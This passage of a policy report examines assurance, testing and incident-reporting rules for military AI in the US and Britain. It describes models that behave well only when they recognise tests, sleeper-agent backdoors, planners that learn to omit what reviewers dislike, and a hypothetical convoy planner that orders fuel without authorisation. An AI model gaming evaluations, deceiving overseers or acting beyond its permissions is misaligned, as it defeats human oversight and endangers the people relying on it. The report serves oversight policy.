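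CLARA's closer integration has a drawback. When the flood estimator is separate, engineers can train it on recorded floods and check it directly. If they train it only through the planner's final decisions, its "flood risk" output may come to measure something else, such as how likely an officer is to reject the road. Teams could guard against this by checking some of the intermediate estimates against known facts, even when the final answers look right.

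### What 300,000 clean tests show

Testing does not require anyone to write down rules, and it can expose a bad network as well as a bad rule. Its weakness is rare failures. Suppose a planner fails on each task with probability p. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, testers look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

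(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. A hundred tests without a failure therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 tests without a failure. At one minute per test, that takes about seven months on a single simulator. If the planner fails once, they need about 474,000 tests in all.

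The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use and differ enough from one another. Running 300,000 versions of the same dry-weather journey would reveal almost nothing about floods. The calculation also assumes that the planner stays the same. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models makes this harder, because strictly speaking the test count restarts with each new model.

The bound does not hold if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose the planner recognises a fraction r of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, but fails at a rate q in the rest and in real use. The failure rate that testers measure is (1 − r) × q. After 300,000 tests without a failure, they can say that this rate is below 1 in 100,000, so the limit on q is 1 in 100,000 divided by (1 − r). If the planner recognises 80 per cent of tests, its real failure rate could be as high as 1 in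 20,000. If it recognises 99.9 per cent, the rate could be as high as 1 in 100, and if it recognises them all, the tests set no limit.

These numbers are plausible, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 often indicated on some tests that it might be under evaluation. Testers usually do not know r either, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic's sleeper agents are an extreme case, since a million tests with prompts dated 2023 would have found nothing. Any contract that relies on acceptance tests has the same weakness. AIQ does too, because it uses evaluation results to predict behaviour elsewhere. Its 2024 announcement does not discuss models that recognise evaluations. AI Forge's original challenge on predictive evaluation addressed the problem directly.

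Proof has an advantage here. If the software checks the bridge rule before every journey, the planner cannot send a 50-tonne lorry over a 40-tonne bridge, whether or not it treats the journey as a test. This protection extends only to what the rules cover. A network could give accurate flood estimates during tests and misleading ones afterwards without breaking any rule, so the brigade would have to keep comparing the estimates with actual floods after the planner entered service.

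### When the rules are wrong

Proofs and most tests check a system's behaviour against a specification, a statement of what the system should do. Alignment also requires that the specification capture what people want, and that the system act on those wishes in situations the specification does not cover. Grosof lists "robustly follows intent" among CLARA's potential future benefits, but none of the programme's metrics measures it.

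One of Grosof's examples is a rule against striking a target that is too close to a school bus. A system that proves it has obeyed this rule could still strike beside an ambulance if nobody wrote a rule about ambulances. The bidder who asked about calibration also asked how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before an attack may put a school bus at risk. DARPA's answer discussed probabilities and their limits but did not address that question. A logic-based system can apply a threshold consistently once someone has chosen it, but choosing it is a moral and legal decision. ASIMOV comes closer to addressing the question. If it succeeds, it will provide ways to measure ethical performance, but commanders and lawyers will still have to decide what level of performance is acceptable.

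Assurance research helps alignment most where people can state a limit in advance. A rule that no convoy leaves without an officer's approval would protect against a planner with the wrong goal as well as one that makes mistakes. This use of assurance is close to AI control. Rules are much harder to write for a general assistant that drafts intelligence reports, because nobody can list every way a report might mislead.

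DARPA may also be too dismissive of external checks. The Pentagon buys its most capable models from companies unlikely to rebuild them around logic for a programme paying $2 million a team. An external checker can work with a closed model and is easier to inspect on its own. It has less information about how the model reached its answer, but it could be in use years earlier.

CLARA's best defence against a bad rule is a person who reads the proof and notices the mistake. It is unclear whether people will, since DARPA's Explainable AI programme found that the effort of reading explanations could make people perform worse. When asked, DARPA said it did not expect the research teams to need the ethics approval required for studies on people, which leaves any such studies to CLARA's independent evaluators. They could put a few plausible but wrong rules into a hackathon task, such as a rule that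 checks the flood risk of each road but not of the whole route, and count how many officers spot them.

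## Britain's civilian alignment grants and military assurance rules

DARPA pays for alignment and assurance research from the defence budget, whereas Britain divides the work between two ministries. The UK AI Security Institute, funded by the science ministry, leads the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research open to researchers in any country. The Ministry of Defence writes assurance rules for the AI it builds, buys and uses. The ministry is not among the fund's listed backers, and its rules do not require alignment research.

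### The Alignment Project

The fund opened in July 2025 with about £15 million from a group of governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined in February 2026. The total rose to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. At the launch exchange rate, £27 million is about $36 million, slightly less than Open Philanthropy expected to spend on technical safety research in five months of 2025.

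The UK AI Security Institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, and would average £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to the 60 projects.

*Our priority research areas*, the institute's statement of what it wants to fund, sets two goals. The first, AI control, is to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt. The second is to design systems that do not attempt them. Both goals concern misaligned systems, so the remit is narrower than AI Forge's, where five of the original fifteen challenges were mainly about enemies. Researchers can use methods from almost any field, and the grant winners include mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists.

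*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a guide for applicants, explains how the institute chose which projects to fund. The institute's researchers judged short proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical usefulness and the team's ability to do the work. Each shortlisted team then spent about three weeks improving its plan with one of these researchers, who took no part in the final assessment. A separate panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. Winners could also request cloud computing, credits for querying commercial models and, where security or safety required it, dedicated hardware. Companies could apply too, but investors in the coalition might take equity in return for funding.

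### Three of the sixty projects

LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should reduce the risk of deception or hidden aims. The system also tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is. The design depends heavily on the written exchange reflecting how the system actually reaches its answers, so CNAS's warning about models that learn to hide their reasoning applies here too.

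Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are using the economics of rules and incentives to study, among other things, what an AI system should remember, because designers can make a system forget in ways that no employer could ask of a person. If the convoy planner kept no record of which officer had rejected which plan, it would find it harder to learn what a particular officer likes to hear, but it might also lose useful corrections. A theory of "memory design" could help a developer decide when that loss is worth accepting.

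Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's numbers during training. Many settings of those numbers can fit the same training data. One might produce a planner that gets supplies through, while another might produce a planner that gets plans approved, and developers cannot easily predict which they will get. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and influence. The researchers will test whether the method works at a meaningful scale and whether it can steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions towards more complex, aligned ones, though someone would still have to determine which solutions are aligned.

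All three projects are closer to basic science than most of AI Forge's challenges. The fund recommended that projects last six to 24 months, so many should still be running. An early paper from the programme, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), concerns attempts to instil good behaviour part-way through a model's training, before the final tuning.

In February 2026 the institute said a second round would open that summer. By August it said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

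### Company money

OpenAI provides about a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and AWS also back it. The advisory board includes Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. These companies have a stake in the findings. A researcher who hopes for another grant, or who needs a company's credits to study its models, may hesitate to publish results that embarrass that company. Some funders may also score applications by their own criteria, which the guide for applicants does not explain.

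There are reasonable answers to this. An independent panel assesses the applications, and most of the money comes from elsewhere. Companies that profit from AI should arguably help pay to make it safe, and a common fund is sensible if each company neglects long-term research because its rivals would share the benefit. Still, readers should be able to see who paid. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) acknowledges Coefficient Giving and the Alignment Project as a whole, so readers cannot tell which coalition members supplied the money.

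Bengio is also on the advisory board, and LawZero won a grant, so possible conflicts are not limited to companies. The guide gives the board no role in choosing projects and says reviewers will consider conflicts of interest from the first stage.

Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026) mentions concerns about digital sovereignty, a country's ability to run its technology without depending on foreign firms. Quinn, in the news site DIGIT, asks whether safety funding can keep pace with the industry's growth. Quinn's concern seems more serious, because the whole fund is worth less than a twentieth of the $800 million combined ceiling on the contracts that the Pentagon gave four AI companies in July 2025.

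### What the defence ministry's directive demands

The UK Ministry of Defence's main rules on AI are in a 2024 directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It covers uses ranging from identifying objects in surveillance images to using language models in personnel work. It also covers logistics planning, so a British AI system for planning convoys would have to comply.

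A project team first rates the system's ethical risks, which include physical harm, bias and unreliable behaviour. The service or agency concerned can handle minor and moderate risks itself. Major risks go to a defence-wide body, and critical ones go to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Further duties apply throughout the system's life.

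| Stage | Who is responsible | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the project | Project team | Assess the ethical risks, take legal advice and get approval at the right level |
| Setting requirements | Project team | Identify the hazards that AI introduces and define the conditions in which it will work |
| Buying | Team placing the contract | Make the supplier show that it is competent and justify its use of other firms' software |
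| Testing | Developers and a separate verification team | Show that the system works in those conditions, including unusual cases, and behaves safely outside them |
| In service | Organisation using the system | Monitor performance, retest after updates and withdraw a system that behaves unacceptably |
| Every year | Board of each service or agency | Send the second permanent under-secretary a statement of ethical assurance, with evidence that can be audited |

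Each service or agency also appoints a senior officer for responsible AI, who makes sure that these processes exist but does not test systems.

The risk rating measures the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended, which is a weakness that matters for alignment. Suppose the convoy planner would be a major risk by itself, but an officer checks every route. The team might then rate the risk as minor and approve the planner locally. That rating assumes the check works even against a planner that has learned to leave out whatever officers dislike, and AI control researchers would want to test that assumption.

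The directive accepts that a neural network's individual decisions may be impossible to explain, and relies on testing to establish the overall risk. A model that can detect tests could therefore pass them and still behave unsafely in service. Monitoring in service offers better protection because it uses real journeys, but the directive requires it only at "an appropriate rate".

Where AI replaces human judgement, a team may argue that the AI is no riskier than the people it replaces. The directive uses route planning as an example. If officers' plans fail badly once in 500 journeys, about 1,500 representative tests without a failure would show with 95 per cent confidence that the AI planner is no worse, which is far more practical than running 300,000 tests. But equal failure rates may not be equally dangerous, since a misaligned planner could repeat the same mistake in every convoy.

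The directive applies to suppliers through the ministry staff who buy from them. If a model will affect safety, for example, the buying team must require the supplier to show that it has suitable people, processes and experience, and evidence for its safety case. Staff must also make sure that the origin of all training and test data is documented. This requirement is difficult to meet for a contractor that builds a planning tool on a commercial language model, because the model's developer may not reveal its training data.

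Teams that cannot meet a requirement may "tailor" the rules if they assess and manage the extra risk. The cover note calls the directive "the aiming point or ideal end state" and tells teams that fall short to plan how they will comply. This flexibility is sensible when many assurance methods are unfinished, but it makes the requirements a given system has met hard for outsiders to know.

### Can anyone see the rules in actual purchases?

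In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Netta Goussac and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, studied how Ukraine, the United States and Britain are speeding up purchases of military AI. They drew on public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and covered operational uses such as weapons and intelligence but not logistics. They found it difficult to establish how governments apply their commitments to responsible AI when buying military AI.

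In 2024 Britain adopted a procurement model that allows at most three years for digital programmes and five for equipment, and favours fielding a basic version early and improving it. The model adds expert checks at the start of a programme, but does not specify how the commitment to responsible AI applies. American policy calls for independent testing and standard contract language on AI. Goussac and Boulanin could not tell how these measures work under compressed timetables, such as a 2023 plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Ukraine lets military units buy directly from an online catalogue of more than 1,000 products. The products reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details are public.

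Secret contracts may contain strong requirements, but the UK Ministry of Defence's own account suggests that the system is immature. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) reports that 17 defence organisations had appointed a senior officer for responsible AI, and describes the work as at a "formative stage". In their statements, all the organisations identified a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. The report also describes a "pressing need for more consistent contract terms" and a risk that some organisations lack the maturity to judge what they are buying. It gives no example of a system that failed its assessment.

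*Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, raises the same problem with contracts. It notes that models can drift as conditions change, so one that tested well may fail six months later. The directive requires monitoring and the procurement model allows for repeated updates, but according to CSIS neither has yet led to concrete contract terms. Without them, a supplier may have no duty to provide the records needed for monitoring.

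Goussac and Boulanin argue that principles can take effect through contracts, because contracts set out what a supplier must deliver and prove. They want governments to publish their expectations, including acceptable error rates and test methods. Britain has moved some way towards this. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, a handbook published by the Defence AI Centre in 2026 indicates how the ministry expects developers to design AI and provide evidence for it. The centre's AI Model Arena, which compares models on performance, reliability, robustness and security, launched in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. But in 2025 outsiders who wanted to read the ministry's ethical risk toolkit had to ask a contact in the ministry or its research laboratory, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*.

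### British and American arrangements compared

The British fund is open to researchers of any nationality, while AI Forge requires its lead researchers to be US citizens or permanent residents. The 60 British-funded projects are in eight countries, according to Capacity, which is fewer than the applications came from. Two of the three projects described above have leaders at American universities, so Britain is helping to pay for work that the United States might have funded.

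The programmes differ less on publication than one might expect. British grant holders own their intellectual property and give the Alignment Project a free licence to use it, but the UK AI Security Institute decides any limits on publication case by case, depending partly on who is paying. AI Forge is clearer, stating a preference for open software licences. AICRAFT's public terms did not settle ownership or publication.

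American researchers get better access to military problems because defence and intelligence agencies helped choose AI Forge's challenges. The British fund accepts projects about defence but does not supply military problems to study. A team could use a British grant to study a simulated convoy planner, but it would have to guess which details matter to an army.

Neither country has a reliable way to bring alignment research into military use. No agency has promised to buy what AI Forge produces. The most natural users of the British fund's research are the AI companies that back it, and they could build a good method into models that the military later buys. JSP 936 could create more direct demand, because British defence teams already have to ask suppliers for evidence. They do not currently have to ask whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, or whether it has learned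 the wrong goal.

There is a strong case for the British arrangement when research addresses general questions, such as why training produces unintended goals. The answers would apply to both civilian and military models, and the best researchers may be foreign or may refuse military money. The American arrangement is better for research that depends on classified networks, serving officers or knowledge of how an enemy behaves.

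Britain could get some of the American advantages without moving the fund to the defence ministry. The ministry could publish a few unclassified problems with realistic data and invite the fund's researchers to work on them. It could also add a test for hidden goals to the Model Arena once researchers have one that works.

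## What Congress has required and proposed on testing and reporting

The US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to assess the AI models it uses. During 2026, members of Congress proposed also requiring AI companies to report security breaches and worrying model behaviour to the Pentagon. Most of these measures, like Britain's JSP 936, concern evidence about how AI systems behave rather than research into why.

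### What the 2026 act requires

Section 1533 creates a team, under the head of the Pentagon's AI office, to write one framework for assessing AI models across the department. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles, according to the copy of the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025). It must also include procedures for using other agencies' assessments, so the Pentagon could rely on tests by CAISI instead of repeating them.

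The most useful item for alignment is a requirement to document how developers built a model, since CNAS wants buyers to know what happened in training. The section does not specify how much detail the documents must give, so the rule could require as little as a list of data sources, or it could cover the rewards used in training and any cheating by the model that the developer noticed.

The Pentagon must use the framework to assess all its "major" AI systems. To count as major, a system must be connected to an important information system, support military or administrative work, and have at least 500 users a year. A convoy planner used across the Army would probably qualify, but a targeting tool with 60 expert users would not, even if it influenced many strikes.

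Section 1535 creates a steering committee on advanced AI, led jointly by the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) lists its duties. The committee must form a policy on systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach artificial general intelligence. It must also study what adversaries are doing and assess whether people will be able to override AI systems through technical or other controls. That last task is the closest the section comes to alignment research, though it requires an assessment, not new methods. The committee must meet at least every three months, so it may meet only three or four times before its report is due.

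Section 1534 creates a task force that must set standard requirements for AI "sandboxes", which the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes as isolated and controlled computing environments. These sandboxes are meant to help the Pentagon experiment with, train and develop AI, whereas AI Forge's sandboxes confine untrusted agents. Researchers could run alignment tests in the Pentagon's sandboxes if it gave them access.

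Section 224 deals with AI research institutes, so it is more like AI Forge than the rules on assessment. An institute would still need a separate appropriation.

| Section | What the Pentagon must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1535 | Set up the steering committee | 1 April 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up the assessment team | 1 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Choose organisations to lead on different AI applications | 1 January 2027 |
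| 1535 | Report to Congress on advanced AI | 31 January 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish the assessment framework | 1 June 2027 |
| 1533 | Finish assessing all major AI systems | 1 January 2028 |

The first two dates have passed, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon met them. The Congressional Research Service's summary appeared six days after the first date and describes the committee only as one the Secretary must create. Section 1533 requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of each step but no public announcement, so the Pentagon could have met the June deadline without outsiders knowing. The steering committee's report should be easier to check because the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part.

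The timetable fits poorly with Defense Secretary Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models. The framework is due almost eighteen months after the law passed, and the Pentagon then has seven months to assess every major system. Developers will have replaced many of today's models by then. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the duty to assess major systems, because statute requires it, but the board may be able to waive individual tests, which the department's framework will set.

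Congress gave security more attention than alignment. Section 1512 requires a policy covering data poisoning, unauthorised access and "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Section 1513 adds security requirements for buying AI. Section 6603 calls for testing standards for the intelligence agencies that cover safety and trustworthiness. Officials could interpret those terms to include hidden goals.

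### Gillibrand's bill, S. 4656

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, on 2 June. The bill would set stronger rules, some for the Pentagon and others for its suppliers.

S. 4656 would require the Pentagon to identify "high-consequence" uses of AI, including support for lethal targeting, some cyber operations and autonomous weapons. An under secretary or higher-ranking official would have to approve each one before operational use. The official would first have to make sure that the Pentagon had tested the system realistically, recorded its known failures, trained people to shut it off and arranged to monitor it in service. The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before the first deployment in each category. The bill would also ban AI from selecting nuclear targets and restrict autonomous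 weapons and the analysis of data on Americans.

These rules might not cover the convoy planner. The bill's definition of a high-consequence use mentions "mission-critical logistics", but logistics is not on the list of categories that the Secretary must designate. The Secretary could add it as a use with a material risk of death or major mission failure.

The bill would require suppliers of frontier models to accept a contract clause on reporting. New contracts would include the clause from 30 days after the bill became law, and officials would have 90 days to add it to existing ones. The bill covers any contract "or other agreement", which seems broad enough to include the other transactions that a new clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation would not cover.

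A supplier would have 72 hours to report the theft of model weights (the numbers set by training), a foreign attempt to gain access, a compromised supply chain or the poisoning of data. It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or "materially concerning model behavior", which covers deception, evading safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action and new abilities such as help with biological weapons. The 72-hour deadline would apply if a model tried to copy its own weights to another computer. The bill would also make automated AI research reportable, so it covers both of the dangers that worry CNAS most.

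These duties have two large gaps. They apply only to frontier models that the Secretary of Defense designates, so a reluctant Secretary could keep the list short. Suppliers also do not have to report behaviour they have already disclosed to the Pentagon. This exception avoids repeated reports of a known quirk, but a company could write in a technical document that its model "may sometimes deceive users" and then argue that it need not report a serious deception a year later. The implementation guidance, which the Secretary would have to issue within 90 days, could prevent this by requiring a new report when known behaviour becomes more frequent or causes harm.

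In *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI — sort of*, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association calls Gillibrand's bill "ambitious" for its broad framework for military AI. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed planned to introduce a rival Democratic bill a few days after hers, according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026). Their bill would set rules on how the Pentagon acquires and tests AI.

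### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Four months later, Gillibrand joined Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, in a bill focused on suppliers, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It mainly addresses the risk that spies or disloyal staff might steal or sabotage a model. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would give the Secretary of Defense 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions.

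Companies would have to describe their security practices and name who has access to their models' weights and training. They would also have to disclose past break-ins, evasions of safeguards, "unprompted autonomous actions" and other worrying behaviour. They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete. They would report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovering them, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of discovering that they were material.

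Certification usefully supplements incident reports because it makes a company review its records even when nothing obvious has gone wrong. But it is slow by the standards of Hegseth's strategy. If a developer released a new model the day after certifying and the Pentagon deployed it 30 days later, the model could be in use for almost 60 days before the next certification.

The $100 million threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but it is a poor guide to risk because a start-up with a $20 million contract could supply the model behind a targeting system. Who is covered also depends on how a contract's value is measured. Each of the four July 2025 agreements had a $200 million ceiling, so all four companies would meet the threshold if ceilings count, but some might not if only obligated money counts. S. 4656 avoids the problem because it has no minimum contract size.

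### An unprompted order for fuel

Suppose a company with a $150 million Pentagon agreement supplies the model in the brigade's convoy planner. An officer asks the planner for a draft route. The planner drafts one, then, without being asked, emails a depot to order fuel for the route. The depot's staff assume an officer approved the order. The company had certified its information 30 days earlier.

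| Day | What happens | What the Banks–Gillibrand rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The planner orders the fuel | Nothing yet, because the company does not know |
| 2 | A company engineer finds the email in the logs | The company has to work out whether the behaviour is material |
| 10 | The company concludes that it is | The seven-day period begins |
| 17 | The period ends | The company must have reported the behaviour to the Pentagon |
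| 60 | The next certification is due | The company must certify complete information, including this event |

The company has 17 days in this example because it took eight days to decide that the order mattered. Under S. 4656, the seven days start when a supplier discovers behaviour that the Pentagon's guidance specifies or that "a reasonable person" would think likely to be material. Finding an unauthorised order for fuel would probably meet that test on day 2, so the report would be due on day 9. The Secretary would then have seven days to notify the armed services committees, so Congress would have to be told by day 16, a day before the company's deadline in the table. The S. 4656 rule is better because a company has an obvious reason to delay a decision that starts the reporting period.

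The reporting deadline also depends on the cause of the event. If engineers discover on day 6 that an outsider had changed the planner's instructions, the event is a security incident and the company has until day 9 to report it. If the planner acted without interference, the same fuel order comes under the slower rule. This priority is questionable because, although an outsider's access should be closed quickly, a model that gives orders by itself may be doing so in every brigade that uses it.

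After the report, the Pentagon could use its existing powers. The brigade could stop using the planner or remove its access to email. Officials could ask the company for a fix, place no further orders or end the agreement, depending on its terms. The reporting section of S. 4656 adds no fines and no power to suspend a model. The report would go to the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Secretary would pass it to other offices, including the National Security Agency's AI security centre and Cyber Command. CAISI is not a named recipient, although the Secretary could add it.

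All this depends on someone at the company seeing the email. In May 2026, according to Vincent, eight technology companies agreed to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. A supplier's engineers may not be able to read the logs on those networks. If only soldiers can see what the planner did, a rule that binds the company may never take effect.

### The House programme for incident reports

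Section 1501 of the draft subcommittee text for the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* could fill this gap. It would set up a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Service members, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could make protected reports, so the officer who noticed the strange fuel order could report it whether or not the company knew about it.

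The law firm Wiley describes the proposal in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). An incident would include any event in which an AI system does unintended harm or foreseeably might, exceeds its approved limits, or performs materially worse. A vulnerability would include any exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" that could affect a mission, create a safety risk or lead to unauthorised behaviour. The draft does not make clear who would have to report and who could choose to.

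These definitions would cover many ordinary errors. Suppose 50 brigades each plan 20 routes a day, and one route in 200 contains a mistake that could put a lorry in danger. That makes five incidents a day, or about 1,800 a year, from one fairly reliable planner. A report of an unauthorised fuel order could easily be missed among them.

But analysts could also use a large collection of reports to find misalignment that no single officer would notice. Ordinary mistakes should be spread over weight limits, distances and road closures. If most of the 1,800 reports concerned flooded roads, especially on routes that an officer was about to review, analysts would have good reason to suspect that the planner had learned to leave them out. To find such a pattern, the Pentagon would need to record what the system was doing and who was checking it, as well as what went wrong.

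Section 1512 of the same draft would direct the head of the Pentagon's AI office to create a framework for approving and deploying AI models rapidly. Rapid deployment is compatible with incident reporting if the reports can stop or slow a deployment. Otherwise, the Pentagon would learn about faults faster but not act on them any sooner.

### What testing and disclosure leave out

A company could obey every one of these rules without doing any alignment research. If its planner ordered the fuel, the company would have to report the event and say what it had done to contain it. It might instruct the planner not to email depots, but it would not have to find out why the planner acted without being asked, or whether the same tendency would appear when the planner had access to something other than email. Rosenblatt and Berg's proposal, by contrast, would require reserving computing power to study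 such questions.

Reporting rules can discourage companies from looking for faults, since a company has to report only what it discovers. Suppose two suppliers have models that each deceive users in 0.4 per cent of test runs. The first supplier carries out 10,000 runs and reports 40 deceptions, while the second carries out 500 and reports two. The first looks twenty times worse, although its model is no more deceptive and the company knows much more about it. If officials favoured the supplier with fewer reports, they would be rewarding it for testing less. They could avoid this by collecting the number and type of tests along with the results, and by setting a minimum amount of testing.

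CNAS's warning about written reasoning also applies here, because a developer could avoid awkward reports by training its model to hide signs of bad intent. A sensible rule would protect companies that find and disclose a problem and punish those that hide one.

Disclosure could still help alignment research a good deal. Reports from real use would start to show whether a military setting changes how often models misbehave. S. 4656 would send the reports first to the under secretary who oversees DARPA, so DARPA staff could turn recurring faults into research problems for AI Forge. The bill does not require them to, and its protections for classified and proprietary information might keep university researchers from seeing the reports. Summaries with sensitive details removed would be enough for many purposes.

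### Contractors' objections and the sponsors' answers

Wiley's lawyers make the most detailed case for contractors in their response to the House draft. They call its definitions "incredibly broad" and note that these cover harms the draft doesn't define. They think the rules could affect the pace of AI adoption, and that suppliers may hesitate to share unfinished models with the Pentagon if every weakness has to be reported. They also see the protection for people who report in good faith as weak. It would bar adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone", so officials could still act if they had an additional reason.

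The objection about unfinished models is serious. Early access lets the Pentagon find problems while they are easy to fix, so a rule that made companies wait until a model was polished would reduce safety. Congress could deal with this by applying lighter rules to models in controlled tests and the full rules to models in use. The definitions are also too broad, as the 1,800 route errors suggest, but guidance could solve this by separating minor mistakes from behaviour that nobody authorised.

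Contractors also worry about the total burden of selling to the Pentagon. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) makes this argument against a different provision, which would restrict share buybacks by defence suppliers, warning that "punitive strings" discourage commercial firms from entering the defence market. A frontier AI company with large civilian sales might make the same complaint about quarterly certifications. The complaint would be more believable from a small firm than from one with a $100 million deal, for which a few reporting staff would be a minor cost.

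The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is more favourable to sharing information about cyberattacks. It wants Congress to extend a 2015 law under which companies share data on threats, and argues that sharing forces attackers to work harder and spend more. The same reasoning applies to AI faults, because several branches of the military may use the same model. However, sharing under the 2015 law is voluntary, and companies are more willing to disclose an attack by someone else than evidence that their own product deceived a customer.

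In June 2026, Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, proposed a voluntary approach. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Pentagon issue guidance to AI contractors on guarding against spies and disloyal staff, but contractors would not have to adopt any of the recommended measures. The Pentagon would also study the risks and report to Congress by July 2028. Such guidance would cost little and be uncontroversial, but the Pentagon would not learn from it about a model that had already misbehaved.

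The sponsors of the mandatory rules answer the complaint about speed in different ways. Gillibrand says S. 4656 aims "not to stifle technological progress" but to set clear rules that keep people in charge. Defending the later bill, she told Vincent that the Pentagon is moving towards deploying very powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". Banks argues that enemies are trying to steal American technology and that the Pentagon needs enough "visibility" to stop insider threats.

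Banks's argument supports the security rules much better than the behaviour rules, because a Pentagon worried only about theft would not need to know about a planner that ordered fuel. Gillibrand's argument applies to both. Neither sponsor has publicly addressed the risk that companies will look less hard for faults they have to report, which seems a stronger objection than the cost of compliance.

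S. 4656 partly addresses the narrower complaints. The Secretary would have to publish guidance with examples of reportable incidents, consult the National Security Agency, and protect trade secrets and details of vulnerabilities. An initial report would need to include only what the supplier knows at the time. These provisions would reduce the legal risk for a company acting in good faith, though the bill's reporting section, unlike the House draft, does not protect against contract penalties.

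### The 2027 act and a new Congress

Sponsors of defence bills often try to add them to the yearly authorisation act, because Congress has passed one every year since 1961. The Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include such guardrails in the 2027 act. LawAI, a legal research group, notes that the House and Senate drafts had provisions on autonomous weapons, AI procurement and adversaries' AI. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, reads many parts of both drafts as an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy.

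The version of the bill that the House Armed Services Committee approved included the incident-reporting programme, according to MeriTalk. Every Republican on the committee and several Democrats voted for that version, and 12 Democrats voted against it, although members were voting on the whole bill rather than the programme alone.

On 8 December 2026, the House Armed Services Committee released the final text of the FY2027 National Defense Authorization Act, which the House and Senate had agreed but which was not yet law. Marcia Smith (2026) reports in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* that the bill ran to 4,110 pages and authorised $1.15 trillion, the amount the administration had requested. The House Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day, but the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a measure to keep the government funded.

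The final text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, keeps several measures on research and testing. Section 217 provides for a register of test facilities and for regional test hubs. In the House draft, the register would have included university and nonprofit facilities, which could help researchers find places to run realistic trials. Section 234 sets up a pilot of automated data-security tools for AI systems. Judging by its title, this is a security measure that might help detect poisoned data but not a goal that a model learned on its own.

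Section 211 could matter more to alignment research in the long run. The House subcommittee wanted the under secretary for research and engineering to review each service's budget for research in categories 6.1 to 6.3 and certify whether it was adequate. The draft section's heading said "review and certification", but the final one says "review and guidance". Negotiators may have weakened the under secretary's power, though the heading is only slight evidence of this. Either version would give basic research an advocate inside the Pentagon without reserving any money for alignment. The House had placed the incident-reporting programme among its provisions on cyberspace, so the research title does not show whether that programme survived.

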